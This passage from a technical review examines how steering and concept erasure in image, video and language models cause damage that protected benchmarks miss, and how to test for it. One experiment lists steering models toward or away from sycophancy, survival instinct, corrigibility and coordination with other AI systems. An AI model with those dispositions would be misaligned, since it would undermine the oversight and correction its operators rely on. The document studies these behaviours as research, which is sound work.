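Learned quality scores can be much less sensitive when they rate each video separately. Xu and colleagues used the DOVER model to rate videos generated with and without VideoEraser. VideoEraser changed the aesthetic score from 87.52 to 87.53 and the technical score from 51.21 to 51.59, but accuracy on concepts it was supposed to leave alone fell from 73.6% to 58.7%. A limit on the DOVER scores would not have ruled out an edit that made the generator noticeably worse at following ordinary prompts.

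### Damage to concepts that should survive

Image researchers faced this trade-off first. Safe Latent Diffusion, a 2023 method that guides image generation away from unsafe concepts, offered strength presets from weak to max, which let users choose how much change to accept. Most later papers report one setting and justify it using FID and CLIP similarity on ordinary captions, often from COCO.

Those scores limit the choice of strength only loosely. Fan and colleagues varied the erasure strength η of their method on the image generator Flux, then counted the exposed body parts that a detector found in images generated from 4,703 risky prompts.

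| η | Body parts detected | FID | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 605 | 21.32 | 30.87 |
| 1 | 231 | 21.52 | 30.43 |
| 1.5 | 201 | 21.59 | 30.39 |
| 2 | 182 | 21.67 | 30.35 |
| 3 | 158 | 22.31 | 29.86 |
| 4 | 151 | 23.04 | 29.31 |

With a 2% limit, both scores allow η = 2, the setting Fan and colleagues use. With a 5% limit, both allow 3. With a 10% limit, both allow every setting in the sweep, so the developer would choose 4. The edit removes 423 detections at η = 2 and only 31 more at 4. The two scores agree closely here, but both come from the same kind of prompt, so their agreement doesn't show that more distant or more closely related abilities are safe from damage.

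An experiment with artists' styles shows what quality scores can miss. Fan and colleagues used several methods to erase the styles of 100 artists from Flux while trying to keep the styles of 100 others. They measured how well the images matched each group of styles.

| Method | Match to erased styles | Match to kept styles | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 19.66 | 19.55 | 22.06 |
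| MACE | 22.59 | 28.58 | 23.91 |
| EraseAnything++ | 20.71 | 27.32 | 21.50 |

ESD-u weakened the styles it should have kept about as much as those it should have erased. Its FID on COCO captions is only 3% above the unedited model's, so it would pass a 10% limit. MACE would fail that limit because its FID is 12% above the unedited model's, even though it kept the other artists' styles far better. COCO captions describe everyday photographs, so FID on them is a poor test of whether a model can still imitate painters.

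Erasing one person's face from a video model can also make its depictions of other people less accurate. Ye and colleagues erased one of five public figures at a time from three video models and measured how closely the models' depictions of the other four still resembled the real people. The average similarity fell by 27% in CogVideoX-2B, 34% in CogVideoX-5B and 8% in HunyuanVideo. The researchers had expected some interference because faces resemble one another more than objects do.

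The remedy is to test the neighbours of the erased concept directly. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) does this for image models, and also tests whether attributes leak from the erased object to something else in the picture. For example, if a developer erases "sofa" and then prompts for a red sofa beside a vase, the vase may turn red. FID on ordinary captions would probably miss this, and the red vase might even raise CLIP similarity, because the prompt asked for something red.

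## Language models and damage outside the protected benchmarks

Developers who steer language models usually pick a few of the many ready-made ability tests as protected benchmarks, then use the strongest steering that keeps those scores within a tolerance. Several recent experiments have measured how much damage steering can do to a model while its protected scores stay within that tolerance.

### Perplexity, multiple-choice accuracy and judged coherence

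Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives a probability p to each token that actually comes next. Then

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

If every token gets a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Lower is better.

Researchers use this score in two ways. One is to score the steered model on text that people wrote, such as the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-2. A rise means that steering has made the model worse at predicting that text. The other is to have the steered model generate text and measure how well a second, unsteered model predicts it, on the assumption that predictable text is fluent.

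That assumption can fail badly. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, made eight language models write about chosen concepts, such as carrots, by prompting, fine-tuning and three kinds of steering. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the perplexity of the output had a rank correlation of zero with its fluency, as rated by a judge model. Some of their examples show why:

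| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", over and over | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences on carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 |
| The opening of a story about a rabbit who dreams of the sun | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The repetitive text scores best because each word is easy to guess from the ones before it.

The type-token ratio, a much simpler score, is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. It had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. One steered model kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Written twice, that sentence has 20 words but only six different ones, so the ratio is 0.3. The score did well in this study because the damage was mostly repetition, and Macocco and colleagues doubt that it would detect subtler faults.

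Multiple-choice tests measure knowledge and reasoning. MMLU has exam questions on 57 subjects, ARC-Challenge has science questions, and HellaSwag involves choosing the ending that best continues a description. Researchers often score these tests without having the model write anything, by comparing the probabilities it gives to the possible answers and taking the highest as its choice. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, score MMLU and three other tests this way in a comparison of 23 methods for controlling two Gemma models. Steering can change the probabilities a lot without changing which answer ranks highest. This scoring also can't detect problems that build up over a paragraph, because the model doesn't write one.

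A judge model can also rate coherence or fluency, and its ratings agree moderately well with people's. Macocco and colleagues rated nearly 1,200 texts themselves, and their fluency scores, on a scale from 0 to 2, matched the judge model's about 85% of the time. But in both studies the fluency judge is instructed to ignore relevance and informativeness, so a fluent answer that is false or off topic can still get the top score.

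### Why strong steering damages text

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse steering that adds a multiple of the average difference between activations with and without a concept. They start from a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. Their definitions imply that a strength of λ changes the probability p of each possible next token to

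p′ = p × e^(λM) / (sum of the same product over all tokens)

M is the token's log-odds. It is positive if the token is more likely after text about the concept than after other text, and negative if it is less likely.

Suppose a developer steers a language model towards joy, and the model has only three possible next words. "Joyful" has an M of 2 and starts with a probability of 1%, "happy" has an M of 1 and starts at 9%, and "table" has an M of −1 and starts at 90%.

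| Strength | "Joyful" | "Happy" | "Table" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | 11% | 38% | 51% |
| 2 | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| 3 | 69% | 31% | 1% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 0% |

As the strength increases, "happy" becomes more likely and then less likely, because "joyful" overtakes it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of most tokens rises and then falls in this way, and that only the tokens with the highest M keep rising. At moderate strengths the model can express joy in several ways, but at high strengths it repeats one or two words even where the sentence needs a different word.

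They also calculate that cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, increases in proportion to λ² when λ is near zero, so doubling a weak intervention makes the increase about four times as large. The increase has no term proportional to λ because the unsteered model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy on its training data.

By this argument, any steering makes a perfect model a worse predictor. Benchmark scores can still improve, because real models aren't perfect and benchmarks differ from their training data. Yang and colleagues found that some weak steering raised MMLU accuracy. Reversing the steering direction removed the gains or turned them into losses, so the gains came from the particular concept rather than from small disturbances in general.

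At very high strengths, the loss levels off because most language models rescale their activations to a standard size before computing the output. If the steering vector is much larger than the original activation, almost nothing of the original remains after rescaling, and the model gives the same probabilities for every prompt. It would then give the same answer letter for every multiple-choice question and score about 25% on a test with four options. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text and found both the curve near zero strength and the plateau at high strengths.

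*Why Steering Works* offers a geometric explanation. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, suppose that ordinary activations occupy a small region of activation space and that the later layers have learned to handle only that region. Steering moves an activation along a straight line, and a strong enough push takes it outside. They describe how well the later layers can still use the activation with a validity factor:

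D(λ) = (1 + (λ − λ₀)² / L)^(−p)

D is 1 at λ₀, where the line meets the usual region, and falls towards zero on either side. L and p set how quickly it falls.

They then separate two effects of steering. Preference is how strongly the model favours an answer that shows the concept over a matching answer that doesn't. Utility is how likely the model is to give a valid answer of either kind. In log-odds, they model these as

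preference = (kλ + c) × D(λ) + b

utility = u × D(λ) + a

where k measures how well the steering direction matches the concept, and c, b, u and a are constants. Steering adds to preference through kλ, but validity multiplies both. For example, with λ₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, validity is 0.8 at strength 1, 0.5 at strength 2 and 0.2 at strength 4. With k = 1, steering adds 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8 to preference at those strengths. Going from 2 to 4 therefore weakens the intended effect as well as the quality of the answers.

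The formulas fitted the measured curves closely, with R² above 0.95 in most cases, and the curves had similar shapes whether the researchers steered activations or edited weights. This is good evidence for the shape of the trade-off but weaker evidence for its cause. The preference formula has nine adjustable numbers, because λ₀, L and p take separate values for positive and negative steering. A formula that flexible can fit many smooth curves. Xu, Wu and colleagues also measure utility indirectly, from the probability of two prepared answers, so a model that switches to a different but equally good wording appears to lose utility.

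Neither theory predicts which abilities a particular steering vector will damage first. A developer has to find that out by testing.

### Raj's test of three protected benchmarks

Raj ran the most direct test of hidden degradation, using four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Raj steered each model both to increase and to decrease each of seven behaviours, which gives 56 cases. The behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems.

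For each behaviour and model, Raj chose the layer where steering changed the behaviour most, without looking at capability. At that layer, Raj tested strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5 on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, with 1,400 to 1,500 questions from each. A strength passed if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy was within the tolerance on all three. The tolerances were 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. From the strengths that passed, Raj took the one with the largest effect on the behaviour, or no steering if nothing else passed.

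Raj then fixed every setting and tested each one on new questions. A setting passed if the behaviour still changed in the intended direction and the scores on all three benchmarks stayed within the tolerance, again judged by confidence intervals.

| Tolerance | Cases left unsteered | Steered cases | Survived on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 32 | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 1 | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
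| 5 points | 0 | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The average gain in behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1, was nearly the same on the new questions (0.124) as on those used to choose the settings (0.125). At the 1-point tolerance, 23 of the 24 steered cases kept their effect on behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the limit on capability.

A failure here means only that results on the new questions couldn't rule out an accuracy loss larger than the tolerance. Raj acknowledges that cautious confidence intervals may explain part of the low survival at 1 point.

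The benchmark that came closest to its limit also differed between models. It was most often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and frequently HellaSwag for the other three models. Protecting only MMLU would therefore have allowed stronger steering in some cases, even though all three tests use multiple choice.

### Losses that the protected benchmarks missed

Raj then tested the settings chosen at the 3-point tolerance on two measures that had not been used to choose them. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose by 6.6% on average. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, fell by 10.2 points on average, more than three times the loss allowed on any protected benchmark.

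The GSM8K result is less certain than the average suggests. Raj used only 64 questions, so a loss of 10.2 points means six or seven fewer correct answers. The confidence interval was entirely below zero in 14 of the 56 cases and included zero in the other 42. The average is better evidence of a general loss than any single case because it draws on far more answers. But all the cases use the same 64 questions, and all the cases for a given model are compared with the same unsteered answers. If a model happened to do unusually well without steering, every steered version of it would look worse by comparison.

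The pattern across settings suggests that the damage is real. Larger doses, relative to the typical size of the activations, tended to go with larger losses on GSM8K (rank correlation 0.57) and larger rises in WikiText-2 perplexity (0.82).

GSM8K differs from the protected benchmarks in subject, because it tests arithmetic, and in format, because the model must write out a solution in which one wrong step can ruin the rest. Raj's experiment can't show which difference explains the loss. A multiple-choice mathematics test would have detected the loss if the model got worse at arithmetic, but even a very large one could miss it if the model got worse at writing several correct steps in a row.

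### From multiple choice to free text

Raj had measured the behaviours themselves with multiple-choice questions, comparing the probabilities of two opposite answers. To see whether the effects carried over to ordinary answers, Raj tested each model on 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. The model wrote a full response to each prompt with negative steering, no steering and positive steering. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated how strongly each response showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4.

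| Behaviour | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering towards refusal didn't increase refusal, and hallucination rose slightly after steering against it. The hallucination differences are small, and nobody checked these ratings against human ones, but the ratings give no evidence that steering against hallucination worked in free text.

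The same hallucination steering had worked on new multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. It moved the answers in the intended direction in seven of eight cases. The change of format therefore seems to have mattered more than the change of questions. A developer who relies on multiple-choice tests can overestimate the benefit of steering and underestimate the damage it does.

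Some free-text responses also didn't finish, a failure that multiple-choice tests can't show. Raj capped responses at 2,056 tokens, then reran those that reached the cap with a higher one of 4,096. Llama 3.1 still failed to finish on 7 of 24 prompts when steered away from refusal, and on 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination. No other model or condition had this problem. Both Llama 3.1 settings had met the limits on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag.

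Raj left those 12 prompts out of the ratings for all three conditions, which keeps the comparisons fair. But the ratings therefore cover only prompts where steering produced a complete answer. For Llama 3.1 steered away from refusal, that excludes nearly a third of the prompts.

### Auto Steer and written reasoning

MMLU can reveal much more when the model has to write out its reasoning. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. The user describes a behaviour in words, and the tool generates contrasting examples, picks out features with a sparse autoencoder and sets their strengths. The researchers used it to request 14 styles, such as humorous, technical and empathetic, on 171 MMLU questions, and the models had to reason in writing before they answered. A judge model rated behaviour and coherence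 out of 5.

| Model and score | Unsteered | Prompted | Auto Steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 |
| Llama 8B, coherence | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 |
| Llama 8B, accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% |
| Llama 70B, behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 |
| Llama 70B, coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 |
| Llama 70B, accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% |

The study's headline figures, drops in accuracy from 66% to 46% and from 87% to 73%, compare Auto Steer with prompting. Relative to the unsteered models, accuracy fell by about 18 and 12 points. Both losses are still large, and any of Raj's tolerances would have ruled them out.

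Results for some styles were even worse than the averages. When the 8B model had to be educational, its accuracy was 24.7%, about what guessing would give. When it had to be humorous, accuracy was 32.2% and coherence was 1.4. Requests for a concise or diplomatic style did much less damage, probably because exam answers tend to be that way already.

Lost knowledge is only one possible reason for the drop. Sprejer and colleagues mark a response as wrong if it lacks the required answer tag, and responses without one were often incoherent. A model could therefore have retained the knowledge but received no credit because its response became incoherent and omitted the tag. The result is much the same for a user, but a test that compared the probabilities of the four options might have shown a smaller loss.

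The study can't show whether a weaker setting would have avoided the damage, because it tested only the strengths that Auto Steer chose.

### Invented facts before repetition

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families at strengths from −5 to 5. They tried to change the topic, sentiment, toxicity or reading level of the models' summaries of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers.

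Quality fell substantially at steering strengths beyond 2 in either direction, though for toxicity steering the decline began above 1. In one Llama model, steering barely made the summaries toxic until a strength of about 2, by which point their quality had already dropped sharply. Braun and colleagues suggest that safety training counteracts weaker steering, and that only steering strong enough to disrupt the model overcomes it. Larger models generally tolerated stronger steering.

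The text got worse as the steering strength increased. The models first invented facts that suited the steering, then repeated words associated with it.

This order matters for choosing a strength because the early damage is harder to measure. A type-token ratio or a fluency rating would detect the repetition, but a summary with an invented fact can still be varied, grammatical and easy to read, so someone has to compare it with the article. Braun and colleagues also scored the summaries by their similarity to reference summaries. That score can fall when a model makes things up, but one false detail in three sentences may barely change it.

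Steering the sentiment of summaries produced more invented facts than steering their reading level, presumably because a cheerful summary of a grim article needs cheerful details that the article doesn't contain.

### Outputs that become too similar

All these scores rate one response at a time. If a steered model answers ten requests for a story with ten pleasant stories about the same picnic, each story can still be fluent, coherent and varied in its vocabulary.

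To detect this, researchers have to compare responses with one another. Macocco and colleagues turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the texts were on average. The more successfully a method introduced its concept, the more alike the texts became. Some of this is unavoidable because the texts share a subject, but part of it came from ruined texts that repeated the concept over and over. The study doesn't measure how much variety remains among the good texts, so a developer who wanted a model to stay inventive would need a further test.

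The same study shows how a good fluency score can mislead. Steering barely increased the amount of text about the concept in instruction-tuned models, the kind that chatbots use, so their near-maximum fluency is little evidence that the methods are safe at strengths that work. Yang and colleagues did get concepts into the answers of two instruction-tuned Gemma models, and found that stronger effects generally came with more side effects.

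### Harm to particular groups of users

A model's average score over many texts can stay almost unchanged while the model gets much worse at a few of them. This happened in 2021 in research on detoxification, which aims to make language models produce less toxic text.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found that simple detoxification methods greatly improved automatic toxicity scores but made the models worse at predicting text about marginalised groups or in their dialects. After strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the automatic scorer when it still rated a text as toxic.

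*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) reached a similar conclusion using prompts in African American English and prompts that mention minority identities. The paper traced the harm to the data used to recognise toxicity, in which the dialect and identity terms tend to appear in text labelled toxic. A model that learns from such data to avoid toxicity also learns to avoid the dialect and the terms.

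An average can hide this. Suppose 2% of the tokens in a test set come from one dialect, and an intervention raises perplexity on those tokens by 65% and leaves the rest unchanged. The average log perplexity rises by 0.02 × ln 1.65 ≈ 0.01, so overall perplexity rises by only about 1%.

Steering could have the same problem if the unsafe examples used to find a direction contain more of one dialect than the safe ones. The direction would then partly represent the dialect. None of the steering experiments above tested for this, but Yang and colleagues found a comparable gap between languages. They found directions using English examples and then gave the steered models the same requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. These are the results for the smaller Gemma model with the simplest kind of steering vector, on scales from 0 to 2:

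| Change from the unsteered model | English | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of the concept | +0.31 | +0.31 |
| Relevance to the request | −0.27 | −0.61 |
| Fluency | −0.26 | −0.58 |

The intended effect was the same, but the damage was more than twice as large outside English. Of the 13 methods compared on this model, which included prompting and fine-tuning, 11 harmed relevance more in the other languages and 9 harmed fluency more. A developer who chose the strength using only English prompts would not have seen this additional damage.

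### Which tests would have caught the damage

Some of these losses need only a wider choice of benchmarks, and others appear only when the model writes freely.

| Damage | A test that could detect it | Free generation needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Worse prediction of ordinary text | Perplexity on text that people wrote | No |
| Worse prediction of one dialect | Perplexity on that dialect, reported separately | No |
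| Wrong solutions to word problems | Written solutions with a known final answer | Yes |
| Answers that never end | Long answers with a high token limit | Yes |
| Invented facts in a summary | Comparison with the source text | Yes |
| Answers that are too similar | Comparison of many answers | Yes |

Raj could have protected WikiText-2 as easily as MMLU, since the test used only 32,768 tokens per model and didn't require the model to generate text. Word problems take longer to test because the model has to generate each solution, but a program can check the final number. Invented facts take the most work to detect, because a person or a capable judge model has to read both the summary and its source.

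Adding more benchmarks helps only if the developer sets a limit on each one. Yang and colleagues convert 11 side effects to a scale from 0 to 1 and average them into one score. If a model lost 50 points of accuracy in mathematics and nothing else changed, that average would worsen by less than 0.05. One of the strongest steering methods they tested had an average loss of 0.12 on the larger model. That average could come from a moderate decline in everything, or from the near-total loss of one ability and small declines elsewhere, so they also report the separate scores.

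Free generation also has to run long enough for normal answers to finish. Yang and colleagues cut off responses at 128 tokens before judging their fluency, and Macocco and colleagues used a limit of 100. These limits are long enough to reveal a model that repeats "carrot" from the start, but too short to distinguish the Llama 3.1 answers that were still going after 4,096 tokens from normal answers, which would often reach the limit too.

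## Ways to choose and check a strength

Many of these failures come from how developers test a setting, so better tests can catch them without changing the steering method. Each test requires extra data, computing time or human attention, and detects only certain kinds of damage.

### Scoring each output for safety and usefulness

The most useful change is to judge each output for both safety and usefulness and count those that pass both. The developer needs three sets of prompts: risky ones, borderline ones that only look risky (such as a request for a video of a nude marble statue), and plainly harmless ones. The model generates a video for each prompt with and without steering, using the same random seed so that both videos start from the same noise. For a risky prompt, a video is useful if it is watchable and keeps the harmless parts of the request. For the other prompts, it is useful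 if it shows what the user asked for.

Blank videos then no longer count as successes, and the borderline prompts show which settings remove too much. The pairs also show which videos steering fixed and which it ruined.

The developer should keep the joint rates for the three sets separate. Suppose a setting raises the joint rate by 30 points on risky prompts and lowers it by 2 points on harmless ones. If 1% of 10,000 real requests are risky and the rest are harmless, users get 30 more good outputs on the risky requests and 198 fewer on the harmless ones. The setting may still be worthwhile, because a harmful video can do more damage than a poor one, but an average over equal-sized sets would hide this tradeoff.

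Kundu and colleagues use the same prompts and seeds for their steered and unsteered videos, so on risky prompts they would only need to decide what counts as acceptable quality. For a small model, their whole procedure takes under 24 hours on one graphics processor. If that covers about 1,500 videos, adding 500 borderline and 500 harmless pairs of videos would take up to 32 more hours. Each additional strength tested would need 1,500 more steered videos, which would take up to 24 hours.

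A joint score measures only the qualities it combines. Yang and colleagues chose strengths using the harmonic mean of each response's ratings for concept, relevance and fluency. On that score, a steering method called A-PSR did better than a prompt written by a language model. But when they measured 11 side effects, no activation-steering method produced a stronger effect than the prompt without also doing more damage. Prompting is easy to test, so it is a good comparison for any steering method that aims to change a language model's behaviour.

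### Freezing the setting before the final test

To guard against lucky scores, the developer can use separate parts of the data to find the direction, to choose the layer and strength, and to run a final test. The developer fixes every setting, including the judge's threshold, before the final test.

If the setting fails the final test, the developer can choose another but needs fresh data to test it, because a test used to reject one setting after another becomes part of the selection. Raj never chose again after a failure, so the low survival rate at the 1-point tolerance is informative.

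Using separate examples for each step takes a lot of data. Raj had 340 examples for corrigibility and used 204 to find the direction, which left 68 for choosing the setting and 68 for the final test.

Fresh examples from the same source can also be too similar to the old ones. Yang and colleagues fixed one strength per method using English prompts, then measured how much of the gain in the joint score remained in four other languages. On the smaller Gemma model, prompting kept all of its gain and A-PSR kept 92%, but the simplest steering vector kept only 46%. Raj tested sycophancy directions from political questions on language research questions, and vice versa, and found a similar loss. In the nine cases with a clear gain on the original subject, the median share of the gain that carried over was 46.5%.

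### Holding back scores as alarms

A developer can leave a few scores out of the selection and look at them only after freezing the setting. These scores can reveal damage that the selection rule doesn't limit. Raj used GSM8K and WikiText-2 this way and found losses that hadn't shown up on the three protected benchmarks.

An alarm is most informative if it differs from the protected scores in both what it measures and its format. For example, a developer who selects videos with VideoAlign might hold back both a score based on tracked motion and a count of videos that barely move. The developer should decide beforehand how large a change would call for an investigation.

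Choosing a strength that protects certain scores favours settings that did well on those scores by luck or that cause damage the scores don't measure. Keeping one score out of the selection therefore gives a more trustworthy check than protecting every score. The drawback is that this score only detects damage after the choice. If the developer then retunes the strength to improve that score, it becomes part of the selection, and the developer needs a new one for the check.

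### How many questions a tolerance needs

If a rule uses only the measured loss, some harmful settings will pass by chance. Raj's rule is stricter because it applies the tolerance to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, but with too few questions it also rejects settings that do no harm.

To calculate the interval, give each question +1 if steering turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is d, the net change in accuracy. If c is the share of questions whose correctness changes and n is the number of questions, then

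margin = 1.96 × √((c − d²) / n)

Suppose steering corrects 75 of 1,500 answers and makes another 75 wrong. Then c is 0.10, d is 0, and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.10/1,500) = 0.016, or 1.6 points. The interval runs from −1.6 to +1.6 points, so the setting fails a 1-point tolerance even though accuracy hasn't changed.

With no net change, the number of questions needed for a margin of m is

n = 1.96² × c / m²

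For a 1-point margin, this gives about 3,800 questions. The number depends on how many answers steering changes:

| Answers whose correctness changes | Margin with 1,500 questions | Questions for a 1-point margin | Chance that a harmless setting passes with 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7 points | about 770 | 78% |
| 5% | 1.1 points | about 1,900 | 41% |
| 10% | 1.6 points | about 3,800 | 23% |
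| 20% | 2.3 points | about 7,700 | 14% |

Even with a 1-point margin, a harmless setting won't pass reliably. Its measured accuracy will be slightly below the unsteered model's about half the time, and it will then fail. In the 10% case, the developer would need about 7,800 questions to give a harmless setting an 80% chance of passing. Some benchmarks are too small for that, such as ARC-Challenge, which has only 2,590 questions, all of which Raj used.

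A 3-point tolerance is much easier to test. In the 10% case, a harmless setting would pass about 96% of the time with 1,500 questions.

Using the same questions for both models makes the margin of error on the difference between their scores much smaller. If the steered and unsteered models each answered a different set of 1,500 questions and got 60% right, the margin would be 3.5 points instead of 1.6.

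Alarms also need enough questions to be reliable. If steering switches 20% of GSM8K answers between right and wrong with no net loss in accuracy, the 95% margin of error on the change in accuracy is 11 points with Raj's 64 questions. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 850 questions.

### Controls for general disruption

Steering may change a behaviour only because it disturbs the model. To check, a developer can repeat the final test with random directions in place of the chosen one. If they have the same effect, the chosen direction has no special connection to the behaviour.

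The simplest control is a random vector of the same length, but vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. A stricter control matches the change in the model's output on unrelated prompts. The usual measure is KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. For a small push of strength λ along a unit vector v,

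KL ≈ ½ λ² vᵀFv

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to movement in each direction. If vᵀFv is 4 for the real direction and 1 for a random one, equal strengths give the real direction four times the KL divergence. The random direction needs twice the strength to match it.

Raj applied these controls to 109 frozen settings, with 20 control directions of each kind per setting. For a third kind of control, Raj recalculated the steering vector after randomly swapping the labels within pairs of examples. The real directions had an average effect of 0.124.

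| Control | Average effect | Settings where the real direction beat the top 2.5% of its controls |
|---|---|---|
| Random, same length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Swapped labels, same length | 0.001 | 73% |
| Random, same change on unrelated prompts | 0.003 | 84% |

The learned directions therefore matter, but passing this test doesn't make a setting safe to use, since these same settings lowered GSM8K scores. Running the controls on the alarm scores too would show whether the damage comes from general disruption or from the particular direction.

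In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found a larger effect from random directions. They steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy and compared the effect with that of 960 control directions, all matched for KL divergence on neutral prompts. Purely random directions produced on average 26.5% of the real direction's effect. The difference may arise because Raj averaged over settings that increase a behaviour and settings that decrease it. If disruption always shifts a behaviour the same way, its effects would largely cancel in that average.

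Randomly swapping labels is a stricter control than it may seem. Some of the resulting directions can be close copies of the real one, so the real direction can fail the comparison. If every pair of examples gave exactly the same difference, random swaps and rescaling would produce either the original direction or its exact opposite, unless the differences cancelled completely. In the experiment by Luo, Liang and Xuan, a quarter of the swapped-label directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. Four of the 320 had a larger effect than the real direction, and all four had cosines above 0.8. Luo, Liang and Xuan recommend publishing these cosines, which take little work to compute.

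Controls can also vary the prompts. Luo, Liang and Xuan tested two models on 64 facts, presenting each fact in one prompt where the user was wrong and another where the user was right. When the user was wrong, steering made both models favour the correct answer more on both scores. When the user was right, steering preserved correct answers in only one of the four combinations of model and score. In the other three, the models may simply have become more inclined to contradict the user. All four would have looked like successes if the test had included only mistaken users.

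Matched controls require a lot of compute for video. Testing 20 random directions on 500 prompts requires generating 10,000 videos, which would take up to 160 hours at the rate estimated for REINS. Video models also have no next-token probabilities, so a developer would have to match the controls on something else, such as the change in predicted noise on harmless prompts.

### Certifying several limits at once

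Statistical risk control allows a developer to set limits on several scores and keep the chance of approving a bad setting below a chosen level. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turn the choice into a series of hypothesis tests:

1. List the settings and set a limit for each risk, such as an unsafe rate of 10%.
2. For each setting and risk, suppose that the true risk is above its limit, and calculate how likely results this good would then be. This is the p-value. With several risks, keep the largest.
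3. Certify the settings whose p-values are low enough, after allowing for the number of tests.
4. Choose any certified setting, such as the one with the best quality. If there are none, the method gives no answer.

Suppose a developer tests the five strengths of the invented sweep on 500 prompts. At most 10% of the videos may be unsafe, the steered video may lose at most 75% of the quality comparisons, and the chance of certifying a bad setting may be at most 5%. Strength 3 produces 35 unsafe videos and loses 350 comparisons. Its p-values are about 0.012 for safety and 0.006 for quality, and the developer uses the larger one because a setting must meet both limits. The other four strengths clearly break one limit or the other.

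The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of settings. With five settings the threshold is 0.01, so strength 3 narrowly fails. Fixed-sequence testing tests the settings in an order chosen beforehand, each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. Strength 3 passes if it comes first, but if strength 4 comes first, it fails on quality and testing stops with nothing certified.

Choosing the order in which to test settings is difficult when greater strength improves safety but worsens quality. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) chooses the order using a separate part of the data. It drops any setting that another one matches or beats on every score, orders the rest by their estimated p-values, and tests them in that order on the remaining data. As *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026) points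 out, a good order is especially hard to guess when there are many settings, as in a grid of layers and strengths.

The guarantee covers only the measured scores. If the safety judge passes blank frames, they count as safe in the certified unsafe rate. In the example, the method certifies a strength at which the steered video loses 70% of comparisons, because the developer allowed it. The guarantee also assumes that the test prompts are drawn independently from the same source as later prompts, so it doesn't hold against attackers who adapt their prompts. The standard calculation needs a loss for each output, so it can't certify a limit on FVD, which is computed over a whole set of videos.

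Researchers have used Learn then Test with language models, but apparently not yet to choose a steering strength. For example, *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) uses it to certify rules that let a reasoning model stop thinking early, with risk limits from 5% to 20%. A related paper, *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026), uses conformal risk control to limit interventions in answers that were already safe, but it doesn't limit the damage done when an intervention is needed.

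Conformal risk control is also less suited to choosing a strength. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that the method assumes the loss never rises as the control parameter increases. Steering can break this assumption, since very strong steering sometimes weakens the intended effect. The standard guarantee can then fail arbitrarily badly, according to *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026), which offers new guarantees for such cases. Learn then Test doesn't need the assumption.

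### Steering methods with a better trade-off

Developers can also change the steering method to get the same gain in safety with less loss of quality. For this purpose, REINS restores the norm of each channel after adding the direction. Suppose a channel has the values 3 and 4 at two places in a video, so its norm is 5. Adding 5 to both values gives 8 and 9, with a norm of about 12. Scaling them back to a norm of 5 gives about 3.3 and 3.7.

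This rescaling keeps the channel's overall size normal and reduces colour drift, but it can't prevent all damage. As the strength increases, both values in the example approach 3.54, so the channel keeps its norm but loses the difference between the two places. All nine published REINS configurations use the rescaling, so the main results don't show how much it helps.

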